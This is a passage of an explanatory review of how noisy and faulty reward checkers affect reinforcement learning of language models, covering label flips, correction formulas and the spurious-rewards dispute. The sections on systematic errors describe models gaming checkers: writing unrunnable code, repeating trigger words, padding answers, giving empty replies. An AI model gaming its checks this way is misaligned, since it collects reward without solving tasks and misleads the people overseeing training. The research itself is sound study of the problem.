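| One test's result for all 16 attempts | 0.893 | 0.881 | 2 |
| All three results of one attempt | 0.864 | 0.863 | 2 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.852 | 2 |

Flips that affected all the attempts at once made little difference, while flips that affected attempts separately lowered the best score by about four points. Separate flips were also more harmful for GLM4 9B, a model from a different developer, although most of its noisy settings were run only once.

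The researchers varied the flip rate only for whole-grid flips. To avoid picking each run's best moment, they averaged the scores from two fixed points late in training:

| Flip rate | Average late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
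| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At label error rates up to 20%, the averages stay within one point of the clean result. The intervals are several times wider than one point, so a real loss of nearly three points at 20% would also fit the data. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and a different set would add more uncertainty. The drop at 40% is too large to explain easily by chance. At 50%, the average was 0.355, below the untrained model, and results varied enormously between runs.

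### Why whole-group flips do so little damage

Take the four programs from the first section, with correct rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a flip hits the whole group, the rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 1. The standard deviation stays at 0.433 and every deviation from the mean changes sign. The right program's advantage goes from +1.73 to −1.73, and those of the wrong programs go from −0.58 to +0.58. Writing A for the original advantages, the average over many such groups is

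(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

A flip rate of 20% therefore leaves 60% of the signal, still pointing in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues caution that this is exact only for a fixed group in which every attempt gets a test score. They did not flip the penalty for a missing code block, so training still favoured producing code even at 50% noise. GRPO also limits how far a single batch can move the model, and the optimiser rescales the updates, so progress need not fall to 60% as well.

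Flipping rewards separately for each attempt has the same effect on average rewards as flipping them for the whole group, but a different effect on advantages, because GRPO normalises rewards after the flips. Suppose 1 attempt in 16 is right, rewards are 0 or 1, and the flip rate is 10%. If flips hit the whole group, 80% of the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts remains. If they hit attempts separately, about 54% remains by Rad and colleagues' formula, because false positives among the 15 wrong attempts increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. When half of the attempts are right, 80% remains in both cases.

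The near-clean results at noise rates up to 20% therefore come from an unusually mild kind of noise. To produce it, a real checker would have to mark every right attempt in a group wrong and every wrong one right, then judge the next group correctly. Flipping each label separately is closer to what a flaky test machine does, but Plesner and colleagues tested that kind of noise only at the 10% rate.

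The amount of repetition probably helped too. With 48 problems per step and 260 steps, the model saw each training problem about 33 times, with new flips every time. The 1/J² rule implies that a 20% flip rate requires 2.8 times as much data, and a run that long may already have provided enough. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, which made only two passes, a J of 0.7 reduced the improvement by more than a quarter. The two experiments also differ in model, tasks and noise pattern, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to repetition.

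Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test outside coding, on multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% whole-group flips. They ran each setting only once, and the total gain was only six points, so a loss from the flipped rewards would be hard to detect.

In a separate experiment, a language model replaced the unit tests by reading the code and predicting whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differ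 in how often they err and where. A judge's errors can also depend on the content of the response, which none of the four flip patterns imitates.

### Correcting the rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can use a formula to undo the errors' average effect. Cai and colleagues adapted two such corrections from the literature on noisy labels.

The backward correction changes the reward itself:

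corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) ÷ J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so the correction changes an observed 1 to 1.29 and an observed 0 to −0.14. A right attempt gets 1.29 with probability 0.8 and −0.14 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1. A wrong attempt averages 0. The correction requires both error rates, and it is unstable when J is small because dividing by J enlarges the random variation along with the signal. For the same reason, it does not reduce the 1/J² factor in the amount of data needed.

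The forward correction changes the weight with which each attempt enters the update:

weight = FNR if the observed reward is 1, and FNR − 1 if it is 0

With 20% false negatives, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. They average zero for right attempts and −J for wrong ones, or −0.7 in this example. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers directly, and the probability of right answers rises because the probabilities must add up to 1. The expected update points in the same direction as with clean rewards and is J times as large. The formula uses only the false-negative rate, which is easier to estimate for a rule-based matcher because a developer can have a second checker review the answers it rejected.

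Standard GRPO cancels the correction from either formula. Both formulas only stretch or shift the observed rewards, and GRPO's normalisation within each group undoes that. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly.

That makes their results harder to interpret. When errors are purely random, uncorrected rewards already give an expected update in the right direction, so a correction can change only the update's size and variability. The corrected runs differ from the uncorrected ones in the formula and the missing normalisation. The main synthetic experiment compares no training, clean rewards, noisy rewards and the two corrections, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. In that experiment, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to clean training on an average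 of six mathematics benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues also tested the formulas with wrong error rates. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the rates, while the forward correction gave nearly the same results for assumed false-negative rates from 10% to 30%. They take the forward correction's stability as a sign of robustness, but it is also consistent with part of the gain coming from dropping the normalisation.

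For a test with real errors, the researchers used a rule-based matcher and had TinyV recheck some of the answers it rejected. Suppose the matcher accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks. That suggests the matcher wrongly rejected about 100 out of 500 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 20%. The estimate assumes that the matcher never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

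| Model | Untrained | Matcher only | Language-model judge only | Matcher with TinyV rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

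The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain matcher. Rechecking without the correction did worse than the plain matcher for three of the four models. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, the corrected runs beat the plain matcher for two models and fell slightly behind it for the other two.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with "rate, not fate". They set the false-positive rate at 20% and made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, with 5% for standard formats and 45% for riskier ones such as decimals, so J was at least 0.35 for every format. Uncorrected training still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. A positive J therefore did not guarantee learning in this test, where the errors were not strictly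 random because they depended on the format and the same answer to the same question always received the same verdict.

Cai and colleagues show in their appendix that correcting with a single pair of error rates leaves a bias whenever the checker's errors depend on features of the response that training can also change. Such corrections have failed in experiments where the errors depended on the question.

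## Systematic label errors: how training learns the checker's mistakes

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, have triggers that a model can learn to produce, so it can collect more reward without solving more tasks. As it does, the checker's error rates change, and a Youden's J that was high at the start of training can fall below zero.

### How training finds a recurring error

Suppose a checker always accepts one type of wrong answer, which the model at first gives only occasionally, by chance. Rewarding these answers makes them more common in the next batch, while the model unlearns the wrong answers that the checker rejects. The accepted type makes up a growing share of the remaining wrong answers, so the checker's false-positive rate rises.

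In a hypothetical example, a model's attempts are right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones. Another 9.5% of attempts are ordinary wrong answers, which the checker always rejects. The remaining 0.5% are wrong answers of a type that it always accepts. The false-positive rate is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%, so J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is better than many of the checkers described earlier. But wrong answers of the accepted type earn an average reward of 1, while right answers earn only 0.9. A model that maximises reward would therefore give only that type of wrong answer.

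We can see how the mix might change by assuming a simple update rule. In each unit of training time, the rule multiplies each type's share by e (about 2.7) raised to the power of that type's average reward, then rescales all shares to add up to 100%.

| Training time | Right | Ordinary wrong | Accepted wrong type | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.815 | 0.85 |
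| 2 | 97.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.885 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.900 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.901 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.910 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 54.8% | 0.0% | 45.2% | 0.945 | −0.10 |
| 80 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.994 | −0.10 |

Accuracy improves at first because ordinary wrong answers disappear much faster than the type of wrong answer the checker accepts grows. When J reaches −0.1, the accepted type still makes up less than 2% of attempts. Most of the damage comes later. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

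The timing would differ in real training. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, how much an update changes the probability of a type of answer also depends on how often the model gives it, so a type that starts at 0.5% would grow more slowly and could at first become rarer relative to right answers. The result also depends on the checker rejecting some right answers. If it accepted all of them, both types would receive a reward of 1, and the update rule used here would leave their ratio unchanged.

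Even then, a real model's accepted errors can grow faster than its right answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses checkers that never reject a right answer. It finds that a change in the weights that favours right answers over rejected answers may favour accepted errors even more. Accepted errors also contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewarded answers, so the more common they become, the faster they can grow. In the paper's simulations, accuracy improved when accepted errors began as 10% of rewarded answers. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

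### When an error is exploitable

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger, the property that makes the checker accept, often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. A wrong answer that the checker would accept has no effect on training if the model never gives it. Whether a wrong label is active or inactive likewise depends on whether the model gives the answer it applies to.

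Their survey includes several cases in which models found such triggers in existing checkers. In the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to study stock phrases, 94% of the model's outputs eventually became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten maths runs scored by a judging model collapsed, mostly into empty replies, and the habit was established within about 170 steps. Rule-based checkers are also vulnerable. One checker for logic puzzles that ask for a general rule tested only whether the answer labelled the given examples correctly, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule.

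### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The most systematic comparison comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited questions of this kind with known answers. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four attempts at each. The models learned from a checker with a deliberate error, while an exact checker measured their true accuracy.

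The planted errors were either random or systematic. Random errors flipped rewards with a fixed probability. In the systematic false negatives, the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format. In the systematic false positives, it accepted wrong answers close to the true value, or any output that contained a chosen word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

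| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome, as the researchers classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Random: half of wrong answers accepted | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Random: half of right answers rejected | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Right answers rejected if they contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Wrong answers accepted if within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
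| Any output accepted if it contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Any output accepted if it contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The researchers use "delay" to mean that training takes longer but reaches a similar level. Qwen3's results fit that definition well, but OLMo3 was still 13.5 points short of clean training when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers. It is unknown whether a longer run would have closed the gap.

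In the runs that plateau, the model learns to satisfy the checker before it has fully learned arithmetic. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward of 1, which left few groups that produced an update. The Qwen3 model trained with "Certainly" could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts per question, it solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training and 4.0% for the "python" model.

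The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When the researchers halved the tolerance by accepting near misses only above the true value or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo3. A likely reason is that a one-sided tolerance rewards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, even at extreme rates. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 1. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 learned to repeat certain English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. These habits were odd, but both models still had to get the arithmetic right to earn a reward.

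### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

In both models, the reward reinforced the whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to the model's usual answer. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote out a program it could not run and then stated an arbitrary number as the result.

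To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They sample outputs from the untrained model, compute each output's advantage using correct rewards, and average over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these outputs are right more often than the model's other attempts at the same questions. They then trained OLMo3 about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase. These four runs show the pattern:

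| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that is correlated with wrong answers leads to collapse. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with the same correlation tends to disappear as the model learns the task, before training can reinforce it much. Phrases correlated with right answers spread as those answers become more common, and training stalls once the phrases appear everywhere.

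These runs covered only phrases that appeared in 5–15% of outputs at the start of training, so they do not show what happens to much rarer triggers. Conditional advantage is also hard to use as a warning, because calculating it requires correct rewards, which a developer with a faulty checker does not have.

A trigger is less dangerous when it works only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, Qwen3 started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited it. This may be because, as in the worked example, an attempt with a useless program then earns only about 0.5 on average, so solving the sums earns more once the model gets more than half of them right. When the trigger always works, the useless program earns 1, and solving the sums can't earn more than that.

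The same three kinds of outcome appeared across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the effect of a checker's error can depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, but most tolerances for near misses made it collapse instead of levelling off.

Models exploit checkers that are merely too lenient, as well as those with artificial faults such as keywords. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained against several weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt. One weakened checker used a proxy for whether an explanation was sufficient, and the model learned to pad its answers. Training with this checker led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards in every replication, and the difference was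 statistically significant in most.

### Natural false positives in a deployed test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring faults in tests. The training tasks were 250 MBPP problems, and a related project, MBPP+, has generated about 105 extra tests for each. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and ran both sets of tests on them. Zhang defined a problem's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extra tests, out of those that passed the original ones.

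This audit took little compute, and it predicted which problems would often give false rewards. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on the 77 problems it had flagged failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The audit was least reliable on hard problems, where few of the 16 programs passed the original tests. One problem had a leakiness of zero based on a single passing program, but more than half of its rewarded attempts during training were false positives.

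The main experiment compared two ways of rewarding the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Five runs used the original tests and five used only the extra tests, with the same problems, random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success before collecting the data. To meet the criterion, training on the original tests had to give accuracy less than 1.5 points below that from training on the extra tests, measured on 292 other problems scored with extra tests.

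The cost was 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Meanwhile the model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. The leaky tests made progress look larger than it was, but Zhang found no clear loss of ability. Repeating the experiment with two other models gave similar results:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
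| Rank correlation between leakiness and later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged problems, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives with genuinely wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The null result is weaker than it looks. Training improved accuracy by only about two points in total, so the upper end of the interval, 0.74 points, would be roughly a third of the benefit. The extra tests are also imperfect. Some reject correct programs or use invalid inputs, which is partly why only about half of the first model's false positives contained wrong code. About 15% of the rewarded attempts were false positives, so only about 7% were wrong programs. The experiment compares a test suite that passes some wrong programs with one that has different faults, and it provides little evidence about suites that pass many more.

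The false positives also didn't spread as the worked example would suggest. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models either, although the test on Llama could easily have missed an increase of four percentage points. The untrained models already produced most of these wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

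In 12–14% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only incorrect programs. On held-out problems that the audit had flagged, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. But Zhang ran that analysis after seeing the data, and the difference for deepseek-coder was in the opposite direction.

### Why the leaky tests did less damage than the planted words

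A word such as "python" earns a reward on every question, while a missing test in MBPP usually rewards a specific mistake on one problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that this difference explains much of the disagreement between studies. A model uses the same weights for all tasks, so rewarding a wrong answer on one task also makes it more likely on others. Where the checker rejects that answer, training makes it less likely again. This correction weakens as the checker accepts the same mistake on more tasks.

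The researchers tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so the number of accepted mistakes stayed constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same mistake. Before training, accepted mistakes made up 12.8% of rewarded answers. When each problem had a different accepted mistake, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted mistake, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, and true accuracy ended at 84.0%.

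The frequency of the shared mistake varied widely around its average, from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and the median was slightly below the starting value. At a learning rate three times higher, the mistake became much more common in all ten runs, while training still suppressed mistakes that the checker accepted on only one problem. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the link between a mistake being shared across problems and becoming more common, which supports the proposed mechanism.

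This explanation of the results for language models is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues planted the mistakes during earlier training, and nobody has measured how much accepted mistakes overlap between tasks in a real coding run. Zhang's results fit only partly, because the false positives stayed level instead of declining.

The broader pattern is better supported. In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the model can't learn to trigger, in which they include Zhang's leaks, reduce accuracy gradually or have limited effects. They also find that the type of error matters more than the initial error rate. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, as 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The findings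 may also be partly circular, because researchers often learn that an error was exploitable only when a model exploits it.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More attempts help the averages rank right answers above wrong ones when errors are random, but they can reinforce the wrong ranking when an error is exploitable. In the worked example, right answers average 0.9 and the accepted wrong type averages 1. This difference is about three times its standard error after 100 attempts of each and about 33 times after 10,000, so the extra data strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking.

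Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose the same checker assigns the same rewards in two cases, but every answer it accepts is right in one case and some are wrong in the other. Training is then identical in both cases and produces the same log of attempts, rewards and weights. No method that uses only the log can distinguish the two cases, however long the log becomes. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of also rejecting right answers.

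The proof assumes that nothing outside the log helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. In practice, a person can see that an empty reply is not a solution without relying on the checker. Finding accepted errors may therefore still be possible, but it requires information from outside the log.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a 500-million-parameter model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The researchers had made the error easy for the model to find by including it in 30% of the initial training examples. When they checked whether a quarter of the accepted answers were truly correct and used the results to correct the updates,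 accuracy reached 95.2%.

When Egashira and colleagues used their exact checker on one in every ten training steps, most plateaus became delays. With "python", training still collapsed at that frequency, and they had to use the exact checker on every other step to prevent this. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

New tasks can also help if their tests catch the mistake. If the tests of the second-largest-number function miss programs that leave duplicates in, a related task whose tests include a repeated largest number would still give such programs a 0. If Li and colleagues are right, this could also make the mistake less likely on the original task.

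## Do models learn from wrong rewards? The dispute and the re-checked data

A coin-toss reward has a Youden's J of zero, because right and wrong attempts earn it equally often. Accuracy should then only drift, according to Rad and colleagues' equation. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that coin-toss rewards raised a maths model's benchmark score by 21.4 points, and that rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Other researchers have since disputed where these gains came from and whether the "wrong" answers were really wrong.

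### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, on a public set of maths problems called DeepScaleR. They varied the rule that assigned the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| An attempt earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
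| it gave the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it gave a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers took the untrained model's most common answer to each question and kept the questions where it differed from the reference. They then rewarded attempts that gave that answer and gave correct attempts nothing, so J was below zero and the equation predicts a decline.

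Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of attempts at random, instead of half, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When no attempts were rewarded, performance did not change.

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the wrong-answer reward, but Llama models from Meta and OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed flat or got worse. The effect also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, the rewards that ignored the true answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

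### Code that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write code when solving math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on any of the faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

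The researchers also prompted models to use code by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" in training also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas accuracy collapsed under the same reward in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Their idea of conditional advantage would explain the difference, since code tended to accompany right answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models and wrong answers in the arithmetic experiment, but neither group tested the other's models.

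Code does not fully explain the results. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong labels are close to the truth, so rewarding answers that match them reinforces mostly sound reasoning.

The coin toss needs a different explanation because it rewards no particular habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability based on one batch. With the usual setting, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once it is 20% above its value when the attempt was sampled, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it is 20% below. Between these limits, random upward and downward updates cancel out. Outside them, only updates that move the probability back toward its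 original value still take effect.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the resulting bias with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the token never receives the downward correction and can still receive the upward one. Training on coin-toss rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends strongly to do, which happens to be useful for Qwen2.5-Math.

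When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, rewards set by coin toss produced no reliable gain over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. In their first version, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism open. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards*, the version at the 2026 ICML conference, recommends runs with meaningless rewards as a control for new training methods.

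### A starting score that may be too low

Some of the improvement may come from scoring the untrained model too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, gives Shao and colleagues' starting score as 49.4% and the comparison score as 64.3%. If the higher score is right and the final scores stand, the gain from coin-toss rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2.

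Wu and colleagues found a likely cause. The official chat template, the fixed wording that wraps each question, sharply lowers the untrained model's accuracy. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only returned it to the score it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues themselves report that the model is very sensitive to prompts, and that even irrelevant Latin placeholder text could raise its score.

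### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to contamination: the benchmark's problems and solutions were in the model's pretraining data. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
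| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which cannot be solved without the missing text. This is strong evidence that it had memorised much of the benchmark, but it does not show that coin-toss rewards raise its scores by helping it recall what it memorised.

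The researchers generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any training text. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 more, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step expressions. Because the answers had many decimals, they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than its best of 16 attempts before this training. Rewards based on coin tosses or wrong labels gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step ones. Inverting the reward made performance collapse.

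Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. The experiment doesn't establish that, because long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Writing code that cannot run may help a model organise a word problem but do little to help it divide numbers with eleven decimals. If so, we would also expect no gain on the new problems under Shao and colleagues' account.

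In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in a Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained on faulty rewards. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As training on wrong labels went on, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full texts became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the new accuracy this recovered. Copying activations from the feed-forward parts of the network recovered most of it, and recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 before dropping at layer 21. Scaling particular neurons in this region strengthened or weakened the effect.

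The analysis is partly circular because Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by a better method would also meet that definition. On the newer LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Memorisation therefore seems to explain a good part of the gain on old benchmarks, while the smaller gain on new ones has some other source.

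### Does clipping carry a signal?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-toss experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result on clipping. Accuracy often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the researchers calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to an update than the unclipped part did.

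That calculation compares sizes but ignores direction. Under coin-toss rewards, the unclipped part averages out to roughly zero, so a much smaller but consistent push in one direction could still have more effect over hundreds of updates. The contradictory training runs are a stronger objection to the clipping account, but both teams saw large differences between runs with clipping off, so a handful of runs from each cannot settle the dispute.

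Chen and colleagues also examined entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. The greater confidence that comes with lower entropy helps only if the model's favoured answers are mostly right. When the training problems were hard, as with past AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

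The paper proposes that strong models benefit because coin-toss rewards do them less damage. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are right. With correct rewards, the right attempts exceed the group mean by a total of 4. With 14 right attempts, the total is only 1.75, so coin-toss rewards have less signal to destroy. But by the paper's own formula, they destroy all of this signal on average in both cases. The proposal can explain why a strong model's accuracy is steadier, but not why it rises.

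The same study found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with coin-toss rewards and no clipping, then broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Chen and colleagues note that both DeepSeek-R1 and the model the Llama model was built from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen-Math model, also possibly contaminated, did not gain as much. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains, but leaves open whether they require it.

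In a later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi regard the choice between memorisation, clipping and model strength as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

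### Re-checking the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues used for the wrong-answer reward. Eight were correct but had been marked wrong because of incomplete reference answers and failures of the answer matcher.

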